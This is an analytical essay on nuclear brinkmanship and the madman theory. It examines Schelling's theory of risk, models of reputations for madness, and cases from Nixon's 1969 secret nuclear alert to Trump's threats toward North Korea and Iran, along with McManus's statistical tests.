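Pauly and McDermott's main objection to Schelling is that accidents do not start nuclear wars on their own. After a collision, a false warning or even an accidental nuclear explosion, someone must still decide to launch. They make an exception for a doomsday machine, which they think Russia came closest to building. Otherwise a sane leader could always stop. In their version of Schelling's climbing analogy, a climber who slips lands on a ledge, hurt but able to choose between climbing back up and going further down.

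To illustrate the objection, suppose the 3% risk per round combines a 30% chance of a serious incident with a 10% chance that a leader responds to it by starting a nuclear war. If leaders always stop short of war, the second probability is zero, and so is the overall risk, however many incidents there are. Powell had made a related argument in 1985. He argued that when leaders keep control of escalation, the threat that leaves something to chance depends on a particular irrational act, and if that act is implausible, there is nothing to leave to chance.

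Pauly and McDermott reply that such acts are plausible because leaders in a crisis are frightened, angry and often mistaken. They identify three mechanisms. The first is an accident, which is dangerous because nobody can be sure how a leader will react to it. The second is a failure of self-control, in which a leader may escalate out of panic or rage, or because he has misread a warning. The third is a lack of control over others, either because the leader has given subordinates authority to use nuclear weapons or because the enemy also has a choice to make. They argue that chance gives a threatener leverage because people can still choose, and may choose badly.

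They support this with research on revenge and overconfidence, and with cases in which officials used anger as a warning. During the 1973 Middle East war, the Soviet ambassador told Henry Kissinger that leaders in Moscow were so angry that they wanted to send troops. In 1991, US Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq that the American people would demand vengeance if it used chemical or biological weapons. These cases show that experienced officials expected anger to make a threat believable. They are weaker evidence that anger would drive a leader to use nuclear weapons, which has not yet happened in any crisis between nuclear powers.

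The 1914 crisis raises the same question about responsibility. Many strategists have treated the First World War as an accident that happened when leaders lost control of mobilisation. In a roundtable on the article, Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023) recall the historian Marc Trachtenberg's argument that there was no loss of control. He argues that the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, stopped trying to preserve peace and let events take their course. Other scholars dispute this, but if Trachtenberg is right, one of the main precedents for accidental war was partly the result of a decision.

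### What a defender of Schelling can answer

Schelling's list of ways a war might start by accident includes human causes such as panic, madness, mischief and mistakes about the enemy's intentions, and Pauly and McDermott take much of their classification from it. In the last part of his chapter, on what he called the imperfect process of decision, he argued that even an orderly government with calm leaders cannot know in advance what it will do in a crisis. The decision may depend on who is in the room, how forceful they are and whether someone has finished a particular study. An official with delegated authority may decide differently from the president.

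A defender of the theory can accept that someone always chooses and still say that the threatener does not control the choice. A president who orders a quarantine on Monday does not know what he and his advisers will do on Saturday, after a sleepless week and the death of a pilot. The target needs only to believe that the risk is high enough, and a 3% risk has the same effect on its calculation whether it comes from faulty radar or a tired cabinet.

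Even so, the objection limits what the strategy can do. A government can make incidents more frequent by alerting its forces or sending ships closer to the enemy. It has much less control over how its leaders will react, and the target may judge their likely reaction differently. If the target thinks they would start a war over an incident only 1% of the time, the risk per round falls from 3% to 0.3%. The target should then hold out for another round if it sees even a 1.4% chance that the threatener will concede. To restore the original risk, the threatener would need ten times as many incidents, which is impossible if the chance of an incident is already 30% per round.

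Some scholars in the roundtable doubt that these threats achieve much. Joshua Rovner suggests they may produce neither concessions nor escalation. Janice Gross Stein points to the war in Ukraine, where the United States answered Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats by warning of a severe conventional response if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon. It did not give in or make nuclear threats of its own. In their reply, Pauly and McDermott say the net effect of threats that leave something to chance is unclear, and allow that luck may have played a larger part than anyone likes to admit.

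Barash objects to the strategy even where it works, because a state that makes its threat credible by leaving war to chance creates a real risk of war. This makes both sides less secure, including the side that wins the concession. McDermott (2026) argues that hypersonic missiles and the military use of AI increase time pressure and the risk of misperception. This would raise the danger of a crisis even if no government tried to be unpredictable, which weakens the case for adding uncertainty on purpose.

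A threatener whose leaders seem too level-headed can also try to change what the target believes about them, so that the same incident looks more likely to end in war.

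## The madman strategy as an argument

Writers on the madman strategy usually begin with Niccolò Machiavelli, who wrote in the *Discourses on Livy* that it is sometimes very wise to pretend to be mad. His example was Junius Brutus, who played the fool so that the kings of Rome would think him harmless while he waited for a chance to overthrow them. A leader who adopts the modern strategy instead wants opponents to think him more dangerous than he is.

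Ellsberg made the first full argument for the madman strategy in "The Political Uses of Madness", a lecture he gave in Boston on 26 March 1959. Two weeks earlier, he had listed apparent irrationality as the last of his four ways to make a threat plausible, and he now explained how it works. As the political scientist Roseanne McManus summarises his reasoning in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, a victim who would not believe a sane blackmailer's threat of a ruinous war may give in to a blackmailer who is "convincingly mad".

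Ellsberg described two ways a blackmailer can be convincingly mad. He can be unpredictable, so that the victim thinks he is "at least 1% likely to do anything". Or he can be consistent and predictable but have abnormal payoffs. He may not mind war, for example, or may regard anything short of total victory as worthless. A 1% risk is enough to make the victim give in only when the threat is as terrible as nuclear war. A blackmailer known not to mind war can succeed with much smaller threats, because the victim is almost certain he will carry them out.

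Schelling made a similar argument without separating the two forms. He wrote that many attributes of rationality are handicaps in some conflicts, and gave the example of mental patients who get their way because others believe their threats to harm themselves. Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, called this "the rationality of irrationality". In his version of chicken, a driver arrives drunk, tosses whisky bottles out of the window, puts on very dark glasses and then throws out the steering wheel. Throwing out the wheel is a commitment and would work just as well for a sober driver. The bottles and glasses belong to the madman strategy, because a driver who has only these can still swerve and hopes the other driver will doubt that he will.

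Ellsberg did not recommend the strategy to his own government. He told McManus that he had meant the theory as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, and he wrote in his memoirs that he never thought it remotely advisable. Acharya and Grillo (2015), in *War with Crazy Types*, report that Schelling did not think the strategy effective in the nuclear age, whereas Henry Kissinger argued for it and later helped President Nixon use it.

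### Four kinds of perceived madness

McManus expands Ellsberg's two forms into four. Her categories describe how opponents expect a leader to behave, whatever his actual mental health. Opponents who expect a leader to attack without thinking will react much the same way whether they blame a mood disorder or a bad temper.

She first separates leaders with extreme preferences from leaders who sometimes fail to weigh consequences. A leader with extreme preferences calculates normally, but minds the losses of war unusually little, values the prize unusually highly or is unusually drawn to risk. In the game of chicken, a driver who counted the humiliation of giving way as a loss of 200 instead of 10 would calculate normally and choose the collision. A leader who fails to weigh consequences may have normal preferences and still attack in a moment of rage.

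McManus then distinguishes situational madness, which applies only to a particular issue or appears only when someone provokes the leader, from dispositional madness, which affects everything the leader does. Combining the two distinctions gives four types, each with a historical example and a predicted effect on the leader's success in making threats.

| | Extreme preferences | Failure to weigh consequences |
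|---|---|---|
| Situational | Adolf Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938: helpful | Nikita Khrushchev over Berlin, 1958–59: potentially helpful |
| Dispositional | Saddam Hussein against the George W. Bush administration: harmful | Muammar al-Qaddafi against the Reagan administration: harmful |

Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia where many ethnic Germans lived. Several British officials called him mad, but after meeting him Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told his cabinet that he had seen no signs of insanity. Chamberlain was certain that refusing the demand would mean war. He also believed, or at least hoped, that Hitler wanted only to unite the Germans and would then stop, as Hitler had assured him. Britain therefore saw a choice between certain war and possible lasting peace, and gave way.

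Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept a new arrangement for West Berlin that would have ended their military access. Western officials generally thought he expected a war to do great damage. But some had seen him drink heavily and lose his temper, and they feared he might react wildly if they defied him, though none of them suggested he would start a war for no reason. The British government wanted to make concessions, while President Eisenhower accepted the risk and held firm. Khrushchev dropped the ultimatum in September 1959.

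Both reactions make sense if the chance of an outburst was moderate. Suppose a leader who is defied has a 25% chance of losing control and starting a war. A target with a critical risk of 18% should concede, but one that cares more about the issue and has a critical risk of 40% should hold firm. Both targets would concede to a leader whose extreme preferences made war certain. This is why McManus ranks situational extreme preferences above a situational tendency to lose control.

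She expects both kinds of dispositional madness to do harm. British intelligence analysts described Saddam as a rational actor with a taste for risk and a distorted view of costs and benefits. Senior members of the Bush administration believed that he would always seek more power, so they saw little use in a settlement that left him in office. He readmitted weapons inspectors in late 2002, but this did not prevent the invasion. The Clinton administration had concluded that the United States could contain him, so a reputation for madness depends partly on who is judging.

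American officials thought Qaddafi was less capable of calculation than Saddam and might lash out without provocation. If that was true, neither concessions nor threats could reliably influence him. The Reagan administration bombed Libya in 1986, and McManus thinks it probably hoped to kill Qaddafi.

These cases make her argument plausible but cannot prove it. She chose four leaders to illustrate four categories, and the two who failed were far weaker than the United States. That weakness alone might explain why they failed. She replies that the Bush administration attacked partly to stop Saddam from becoming stronger, and that the United States would probably have tolerated more from both men if it had thought them saner. Her reply is reasonable, but two cases cannot separate the effect of weakness from the effect of a reputation for madness.

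The ranking is a problem for anyone defending unpredictability. The most useful of the four reputations is also the most predictable. Britain gave way because it felt sure of what Hitler would do if it refused. Unpredictable anger ranks second and works only on opponents who are already reluctant to take risks.

### Why imitation destroys the signal

McManus assumes that opponents have already decided what kind of leader they face, and does not explain how a leader acquires a reputation for madness. But the madman strategy is meant for sane leaders, so a target that sees wild behaviour has to consider how often sane leaders behave that way too.

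Suppose 5% of leaders are mad and always act wildly in a crisis, and each sane leader acts wildly with probability *x*. Assume also that a mad leader always carries out his threat when defied, and a sane one never does. When the target sees wild behaviour, the probability that the leader is mad is

0.05/(0.05 + 0.95*x*).

In the game of chicken, the target concedes if this probability is at least 18%.

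| Share of sane leaders who act wildly | Chance that a leader who acts wildly is mad | What the target should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | concede |
| 10% | 34% | concede |
| 20% | 21% | concede |
| 30% | 15% | hold |
| 100% | 5% | hold |

The limit is just under 24%, or about four and a half bluffers for every real madman. Below it, the target concedes to anyone who acts wildly, including the bluffers. That gives every other sane leader a reason to bluff, and the signal loses value as more of them do.

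To see where this ends, suppose that acting mad costs a leader 5, perhaps because it frightens his allies. A sane leader who does not bluff must give way and loses 10. If the target concedes to wild behaviour with probability *c*, a bluffer expects

10*c* − 10(1 − *c*) − 5 = 20*c* − 15.

This equals −10 when *c* is 25%. So in equilibrium, about 24% of sane leaders bluff, and the target concedes to wild behaviour one time in four. The bluffers gain nothing on average, because their occasional victories only make up for what they lose by acting mad. The target also resists real madmen three times in four, so nearly 4% of all contests end in disaster. If no sane leader bluffed, the target would recognise a madman at once and concede, and there would be no disasters.

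Making a smaller sacrifice to appear mad does not help. If acting mad required a sacrifice of only 1, the target would concede 5% of the time, and if it required none, the target would never concede. A sacrifice of more than 20 would be convincing, but no sane leader would make it because it would exceed what he could gain by winning.

The result changes if opponents already think there is more than an 18% chance that the leader is mad. The target then does better to concede, even if every sane leader acts wildly. So the strategy can work for a leader who starts with a strong reputation for madness, but it fails for one who has to create that reputation by acting wildly. Praising the strategy in public is therefore unwise, because it suggests to opponents that the behaviour is a bluff. McManus advised President Trump, who had spoken in favour of unpredictability, to stop praising it. A target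 that could test copies of an AI agent in advance would not need to guess from its behaviour in the crisis whether it was mad.

### What the reputation models found

Acharya and Grillo derive a similar result from a game about war. Country A can attack country B or keep the peace. If A attacks, B can surrender or retaliate, and if B retaliates, A can accept an armistice or start a total war. When everyone knows that A is sane, A keeps the peace. B would retaliate against an attack because a sane A would then accept an armistice, and A prefers peace to an armistice.

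Now suppose there is a 1% chance that A is a crazy type that always attacks and always answers retaliation with total war. In one example, B gets 1 if it surrenders, 1.1 if there is an armistice and 0 if there is total war. An armistice is only slightly better for B than surrender, so B's critical risk is about 9%. The risk is at that level when there are ten sane attackers for every crazy one, so a sane A attacks about 10% of the time. B retaliates against about 91% of attacks, because if it surrendered more often, a sane A would always attack.

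War therefore breaks out slightly more than 10% of the time, although the chance that A is crazy is only 1%. Over 90% of these wars are between two sane countries. When A is sane, it does no better on average by attacking than by keeping the peace.

In Acharya and Grillo's full model, either country may be crazy, and B can offer A a settlement after an attack. A sane country must limit its own bluffing to keep its aggression convincing, but it must also resist often enough to discourage the other side from bluffing. When both countries are very likely to be sane, both sometimes pretend to be crazy, and the madman strategy brings no gain or loss on average. If A is more likely to be crazy and B is very probably sane, a sane A can gain by always pretending to be crazy. If B is too likely to be crazy, a sane A does not try the strategy.

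The model gives precise answers because its crazy types follow simple rules, but those rules also limit how far the answers apply. For example, the crazy version of A always attacks unless it gets a sufficiently generous offer. McManus points out that conclusions based on such a narrow definition of madness may not hold for other kinds of madness.

Acharya and Grillo contrast their result with older models, in which the player who builds a reputation ends up better off. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, studied a firm that faces possible competitors in one market after another. Starting a price war against a new competitor loses money in that market, so a sane owner who thought only about that market would let the competitor in. But if competitors see a small chance that the owner always fights, a sane owner may fight the early ones so that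 later ones stay away.

The firm gains because the money it loses early on builds a reputation that benefits it in many markets. Whether a threatener can do the same depends on how much it loses by carrying out the punishment. In the game of chicken, carrying out the threat gives the threatener a payoff 90 lower than backing down, while winning a later contest is worth only 20 more than losing it. A sane threatener would therefore punish only if it expected this to win at least five later contests that it would otherwise lose. A large firm might reasonably expect that from a price war. A government cannot plan to make up the losses of a nuclear war in this way, so it has to rely on a reputation for madness that it has never had to prove.

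Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul's 2000 model is closer to a crisis between two states, because both sides may have a reputation to protect. Each bargainer has a small chance of being a stubborn type who demands a fixed share and never accepts less. Sane bargainers imitate the stubborn ones and wait for each other to give in, so both lose from the delay even when both are sane, much like the two climbers in their war of nerves.

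### When giving way brings no safety

A leader who might start a ruinous war when defied might also start one after the target concedes. The argument so far has assumed that conceding is safe. If it isn't, a reputation for madness is less useful, even when the target fully believes it.

Let *m* be the probability, in the target's eyes, that the threatener is mad, and let *b* be the probability that a mad threatener strikes even after a concession. A target that holds expects 10 − 110*m*, as before. A target that concedes loses 10 if the threatener spares it and 100 if he does not, so it expects

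−10(1 − *mb*) − 100*mb* = −10 − 90*mb*.

Conceding is at least as good as holding when *m*(110 − 90*b*) ≥ 20.

| Chance that a mad threatener strikes after a concession | Belief in madness needed before the target concedes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18% |
| 25% | 23% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 75% | 47% |
| 100% | 100% |

A madman who strikes whether or not his target concedes gains no leverage from his madness. A target that is certain it faces such a madman has no more reason to concede than to resist, and if there is any chance that the threatener is sane, the target should resist.

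Fewer sane leaders can also bluff successfully when the target doubts that conceding will keep it safe. If 5% of leaders are mad and a concession guarantees safety, conceding makes sense for the target until almost 24% of sane leaders act wildly. If a mad leader has a 50% chance of striking even after a concession, that limit falls to about 12%.

A leader cannot easily raise *m* without raising *b*, because the same outbursts are evidence for both. Suppose the target sees a 25% chance that the leader is mad and thinks a mad leader would have a 20% chance of striking after a concession. It would concede if the chance of madness were at least 22%, so it concedes. After another outburst, it puts the chance of madness at 40% and the chance of a strike after a concession at 80%. The chance of madness would now have to be at least 53% for it to concede, so it refuses, even though it finds the threat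 more believable than before. CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox*, the abstract of a talk by McManus at a business school, likewise warns that a very strong reputation for madness makes promises of peace especially hard to believe.

A leader with unlimited ambitions creates a different problem, because he may keep his word today and come back with another demand tomorrow. Suppose that resisting now would settle the matter, and that the target would lose 10 by conceding to each demand. Its critical risk is then 27% if it expects two demands, 55% if it expects five, and 100% if it expects ten, because ten concessions would be as bad as the disaster itself. These figures understate the difficulty if each concession also makes the threatener stronger. McManus describes an earlier model she built with Andrew Kydd, in which a threatener who expects war to do him little harm can have more trouble getting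 his way peacefully. The target fears that he will attack anyway and does not want to be weaker when he does.

The target may even prefer to attack first. Suppose it could remove a leader it knows to be mad, at a loss of 60 to itself. Holding would mean a loss of 100, and the expected loss from conceding exceeds 60 once the chance of a strike after a concession exceeds about 56%. A leader whom nothing can satisfy may therefore invite the attack his reputation was supposed to prevent. *Crazy Like a Fox* (McManus, 2019) also tested the theory on a large set of leaders. It concludes that a reputation for madness harms deterrence because such a leader struggles to make a credible promise of peace.

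Some leaders can reduce the problem by confining their apparent madness to one issue, or to moments when someone defies them. McManus advised Trump to show that his volatility had limits and that he could cooperate with countries willing to make concessions. That advice is hard to follow because a leader has to seem unable to control himself when opponents resist but fully in control when they comply. The more carefully he separates the two, the more calculated his anger looks, and the more likely opponents are to treat it as a bluff.

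The argument for the madman strategy assumes that the target will doubt the leader's sanity when it considers defying him but trust it when it considers obeying. Hitler came close to achieving this in September 1938, when he persuaded enough British officials that he would fight for the Sudetenland but would be satisfied once he had it. The following March he occupied most of what remained of the Czech lands. British leaders then had more reason than ever to believe his threats, but much less reason to think that giving in would bring peace, and within weeks they promised to defend Poland.

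## The record of madman diplomacy

Richard Nixon's attempt to end the Vietnam War in 1969 is the best-documented use of the madman strategy and gave the theory its name. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, reported the phrase in a 1978 memoir, *The Ends of Power*. Haldeman recalled Nixon saying during the 1968 campaign that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to stop the war. Nixon's aides would let slip that he hated communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he controlled nuclear weapons. Nixon expected the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, to sue for peace within days.

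A memoir from ten years later is weak evidence for Nixon's exact words, but documents from his presidency contain the same idea. After years of requesting the release of such documents, the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Kimball (2015) published a selection to accompany their book *Nixon's Nuclear Specter*. In March 1969 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, sent Nixon a paper that recommended making the Soviets worry that the United States was losing patience and "may get out of control". The National Security Archive (2023), a research institute that publishes declassified records, later released the full record of a 1972 conversation in which Kissinger told a defence official that Nixon's strategy was to "push so many chips into the pot" that opponents would think he might be crazy. Krepon (2015), reviewing Burr and Kimball's book in *Nuclear Weapons and Nixon's Madman Theory*,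 did not expect a better book-length case study of coercive nuclear diplomacy to appear.

### The lesson Nixon took from Korea

Nixon, who had been Dwight Eisenhower's vice president, believed that Eisenhower had ended the Korean War in 1953 by threatening China with nuclear weapons. In 1965 Eisenhower told President Johnson that he had sent China a nuclear warning through the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, and that it had played a decisive part in ending the war.

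State Department officials searched their files for the warning and found nothing so specific, Burr and Kimball recount. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, wrote in his notes that he told Nehru only that the United States would probably fight harder if the armistice talks failed, and that the war might then spread. He assumed that Nehru would tell the Chinese. Burr and Kimball think other considerations mattered far more to Mao Zedong. Stalin had also died that March, and his successors wanted the war to end.

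Nixon therefore modelled his policy on a warning that may not have worked. The warning looked effective because the armistice came two months later, but the armistice might have come anyway. Most claims that a madman strategy worked have the same weakness.

### The ultimatum to Hanoi

Nixon wanted North Vietnam to withdraw its troops from the South while the United States withdrew its own, and he wanted Soviet help. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) reports that he told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that Moscow supplied 85% of North Vietnam's weapons and had great influence there.

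Nixon's administration began planning signals a week after he took office. Military staff drew up a list of "indicator actions", some real and some feigned, meant to make Hanoi fear a major escalation. The most extreme was to hint at a nuclear, chemical or biological attack, partly by sending weapons experts to the Far East. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, passed the list to Kissinger but wrote that its disadvantages impressed him more than the chance of progress. Another signal was the bombing of enemy positions in Cambodia, which Nixon began secretly on 17 March, but the peace talks in Paris remained deadlocked, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War*.

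In the spring the US Navy pretended to prepare to mine Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port. Carrier pilots practised laying mines in Subic Bay in the Philippines. The exercise was hoped to put Hanoi's leaders in a "state of indecision", but they conceded nothing. Two investigators for a US Senate committee learned of a shipment of 1,000 mines that August and suspected that Nixon was about to widen the war. The committee's chairman, J. William Fulbright, soon raised the danger with Laird.

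On 15 July Nixon asked a French intermediary, Jean Sainteny, to warn Hanoi orally that he would resort to "measures of great consequence and force" if the talks had produced no solution by 1 November. Ho Chi Minh replied in August, repeating that American troops had to leave.

The attack planned to back up this ultimatum was code-named Duck Hook. The navy's first version, from July, was a 50-page plan to mine Haiphong. Kissinger and his aides decided mining would not be enough, and by early October they had added bombing of cities and industry. A September paper included two nuclear options. One would have used low-fallout weapons to close three passes between North Vietnam and Laos, and the other would have cut two railway lines to China. Burr and Kimball think this was perhaps the only time Nixon's White House planners put nuclear options on paper.

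Nixon abandoned Duck Hook in October and let his deadline pass without attacking. Opponents of the war had organised large demonstrations for 15 October and mid-November, on either side of the deadline. He feared that an attack between the two would produce "horrible results" at home, and he did not want it to look like a reaction to the protests. Laird criticised a similar plan by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, warning that the United States might lose over 100 aircraft in five days without achieving anything decisive.

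Nixon and Kissinger had already given their opponents a reason to doubt the threat. In May, Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that Nixon would accept any political system in South Vietnam as long as a "fairly reasonable interval" passed after an agreement. This suggested that Nixon wanted to leave Vietnam without embarrassment and was unlikely to start a nuclear war over the terms. Anyone who read an American newspaper could also see that the war was hurting him politically at home.

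### The secret nuclear alert

Nixon had dropped the attack but still wanted to frighten Moscow before the deadline. From 13 to 30 October he kept American nuclear forces around the world at a higher state of readiness. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, stopped its training flights and prepared more aircraft for immediate take-off. The navy sent as many missile submarines to sea as it could, moved warships in several oceans, and shadowed Soviet merchant ships on their way to Haiphong. In the last days of the alert, B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew circuits over Alaska in an operation called Giant Lance.

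The Pentagon's orders were hard to carry out well. The measures had to be "discernible to the Soviets" but not threatening, and the American public and allied governments were not supposed to notice them. The alert came with no demand, so a Soviet officer who spotted unusual activity would have had to guess that it concerned Vietnam.

American commanders also had to guess the operation's purpose. On 6 November General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote to Laird that he could not easily measure its success because its objectives were unknown. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) reports that State Department historians later searched the full classified record and found no definitive explanation. Nixon may have wanted Moscow to put pressure on Hanoi, or he may have wanted to stop the Soviet Union from attacking China's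 nuclear facilities, which intelligence reports suggested it was considering during a border dispute.

Vietnam is the better-supported explanation for the alert. Haldeman wrote in his diary on 17 October that Kissinger had "all sorts of signal-type activity" under way to jar the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. Kissinger had also asked for a plan showing that the United States was getting ready for any eventuality "on or about 1 November", the date in the ultimatum. But Soviet leaders had neither the diary nor Kissinger's memorandum. Their own forces were in a confrontation with China, and they could reasonably have thought the American alert was related to it.

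### What Moscow noticed

The Soviet navy noticed the American warships in the Gulf of Aden, and the Joint Chiefs recommended continuing the exercise there to hold its attention. On 21 October Soviet ships in the Red Sea reversed course. American intelligence listed other Soviet movements that might have been reactions, but most of the details remain secret. The CIA reported on 27 October that it had seen no sign of "acute concern" in Moscow, and that Soviet and Chinese diplomats and news media had shown no reaction to the alert.

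Researchers have found no evidence in Soviet sources, including the memoirs of senior officials, that Soviet leaders knew about the alert, though they may have known and kept quiet. The National Security Archive concludes that the alert did not change Moscow's policy on Vietnam or Hanoi's negotiating position in Paris.

A hint works only if its target notices it, understands it and takes it seriously. Suppose Soviet leaders had a 50% chance of hearing about the alert, a 40% chance of then connecting it with Vietnam, and a 25% chance of then taking the danger seriously enough to act. The alert would then have had a 5% chance of working. Its secrecy made the threat easy to miss. Nixon could have made the connection with Vietnam obvious by stating a demand, but he would then have looked weaker if Moscow ignored it.

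### Accident risks during the alert

In *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), political scientist Scott Sagan and historian Jeremi Suri conclude that the operation "produced the worst of all worlds" because it was both ineffective and dangerous. They found that officials and commanders fought some of the president's orders, ignored others, and carried out others more vigorously in ways that suited their own organisations, so many details of the alert reflected the interests of commanders and lower-level officials. A Soviet analyst who studied those details for clues to Nixon's state of mind would have learned partly about the habits of the American military.

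The air force had ended its routine flights with nuclear weapons in 1968, after a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland. Giant Lance put nuclear-armed bombers back in the air for a few days in October 1969, which again risked a crash.

The alert also coincided with High Heels, an annual worldwide exercise in which commanders rehearsed nuclear war. A defence intelligence official warned that the Soviets might intercept a practice message about using nuclear weapons while also seeing real preparations and unexplained radio silence. The exercise might also delay genuine reports about Soviet reactions. Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, so Laird cut the exercise back to officials in the Washington area. Planners also rejected extra reconnaissance flights around the Soviet Union because of the risk of an incident.

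These precautions made the alert safer, and nothing went wrong. But any remaining risk could do little to help Nixon, because a target has no reason to concede over a risk it does not see. The same was true of the hidden dangers of the Cuban crisis.

Later events offer only weak support for the strategy. Nixon did mine Haiphong in May 1972 and bombed Hanoi heavily that December, and North Vietnam signed a peace agreement the following month. But the agreement let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South, so Nixon did not get the mutual withdrawal he had demanded in 1969. By then he was also using force on a large scale, which makes it hard to credit the result to a reputation for madness.

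The other case is the nuclear alert during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, when Moscow seemed ready to send troops to the Middle East. The National Security Archive says Kissinger followed the madman strategy in that war even though Nixon was absent. The Soviet troops never came, but historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders had meant to send them.

### Khrushchev's deadlines over Berlin

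Nikita Khrushchev had more success than Nixon in making his opponents nervous. His 1958 ultimatum over West Berlin won him a conference of foreign ministers and an invitation to the United States, although Western troops stayed in the city. In June 1961 he gave President Kennedy a new deadline of the end of the year. Kennedy enlarged the army and called up reservists, and Khrushchev dropped the deadline in October.

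By then East Germany had built the Berlin Wall, which did not need Western consent and solved Khrushchev's most urgent problem, the flight of East Germans to the West. His threats brought negotiations but never the Western withdrawal he demanded. Each deadline he abandoned also gave his opponents some reason to expect him to abandon the next.

### Trump and North Korea

President Trump has used threats far more openly than Nixon did. During North Korea's missile tests in August 2017, he promised to meet further threats with "fire and fury", and in January 2018 he boasted that his nuclear button was bigger than Kim Jong Un's. The two men met in Singapore that June. *Four Types of Madness* (McManus, 2019) records Trump's claim in February 2019 that his approach, which people had called crazy, had brought North Korea to the bargaining table.

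The timing fits Trump's claim, but Kim had other reasons to talk. In November 2017 he tested a missile that could apparently reach any part of the United States, and declared his nuclear force complete. He could then negotiate from a stronger position, and a meeting with an American president was valuable to him in itself. Trump's threats may have hastened the meeting, but they did not achieve disarmament. A second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended without an agreement.

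The political scientist Stephen Walt, whom McManus cites, objects more broadly that it is hard to find leaders with a reputation for madness who have succeeded in foreign policy.

### Tariffs and Iran

On 2 April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country. A week later, after investors had sold US government bonds, he suspended most of the increases for 90 days. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had called the tariffs a negotiating strategy. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* accepts that the tariffs could have a strategic logic under the madman theory, but predicts that the strategy will probably fail.

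Tariffs are a poor test of the theory because a president can threaten them believably without seeming mad. They hurt the country that imposes them, but much less than a war would, and the president can raise or lower them in small steps. Other governments can watch how he reacts to the damage. In May 2025 the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong called the pattern he saw in Trump's reactions "TACO", for "Trump always chickens out".

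Iran is a harder case. On 19 June 2025 the White House said Trump would decide within two weeks whether to attack, and American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites three days later. The uncertainty was useful because it helped conceal the timing of the attack, but concealment does not give the target a reason to concede beforehand.

James Boys, who studies American politics at University College London and wrote the book *US Grand Strategy and the Madman Theory*, gives a qualified defence of the strategy in *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (Washington Examiner, 6 August 2026). He credits Trump's first-term approach with a replacement for the North American trade agreement, new trade deals with Japan and South Korea, and higher military spending by NATO allies.

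Other explanations could account for at least some of these results. In 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, NATO members had already promised to spend more on defence. Canada and Mexico depended heavily on the American market, so a threat to leave the trade agreement would have worried them even if they had thought Trump sane.

Boys adds that Trump has carried out many of his threats, including sweeping tariffs and the bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities. Governments often assumed he was bluffing and realised too late that he was acting on views he had held for decades. If that is right, they underestimated his consistency and could have predicted him better by taking his old opinions seriously, so these cases do little to support being unpredictable.

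Boys also accepts that an opponent may dismiss a madman's threat, strike first or see no point in negotiating. Boys writes that by August 2026, Trump's claims of imminent peace with Iran had been followed by more fighting. Iranian leaders would have had good reason to wonder whether a concession would stop the bombing. Boys expects Trump's approach to become more predictable towards the end of his term, making opponents more likely to call his bluff.

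He concedes that only Trump knows how much of the behaviour is deliberate. Outside observers have the same problem with any leader, because well-feigned madness looks like real madness. If Trump's threats reflect his sincere views, his successes are weak evidence of whether a calm leader could gain by pretending to be mad.

### Measuring a reputation for madness

Individual cases allow too many explanations, so McManus looked for a pattern across many leaders. *Crazy Like a Fox*, her article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, was the first large statistical test of the theory.

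McManus measured reputations from English-language news reports published between 1986 and 2010. Her assistants searched for words such as "crazy", "insane", "irrational", "unpredictable" and "erratic" within five words of "leader", "president" or "prime minister". They also searched for "hawkish" and "resolute", to compare a reputation for madness with one for toughness. They read each result and recorded the relevant ones, following rules set out in her online appendix. They counted descriptions of a leader's personality, policy or decisions, even in quotations, but not descriptions of his tone of voice, denials that he was irrational, or anything he said about himself.

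These words will appear more often for a leader who gets more press coverage, so McManus divided each count by the number of articles she would expect about an average leader of a similar country. The adjustment matters a great deal for American presidents, who could expect about 44,600 more articles a year than other leaders in comparable circumstances.

Her first test was about deterrence. For each pair of countries in each year, she examined whether one started a militarised dispute with the other, which could mean a threat, a show of force or an attack. In her second test, she examined whether the targets in 759 disputes responded with military threats or force. If a target did not, the country that started the dispute had at least avoided military resistance.

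McManus later found that she had miscoded the relative power of the two countries, so the figures below come from her corrected results. The first column shows the average rates in her data, and the others show how, by her estimates, those rates would change for an otherwise similar leader.

| | No madness reputation | Slight | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that another country starts a dispute with this leader in a given year | 0.7% | 1.1% | 6.0% |
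| Chance that the target resists when this leader starts a dispute | 42% | 35% | 59% |
| Chance that this leader resists when another country starts a dispute | 42% | 34% | 22% |

The first row is the clearest evidence against the madman strategy. Other countries are much more likely to start disputes with a leader who has a strong reputation for madness. The effect remained large when McManus left out quotations, used only non-American sources, or averaged reputations over ten years.

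The evidence in the second row is more mixed. Targets resist leaders with a strong reputation for madness more often, but such leaders started only about 14 of the 759 disputes, and the effect disappears when McManus averages reputations over five or ten years. The apparent benefit of a slight reputation for madness in the second and third rows could easily be due to chance.

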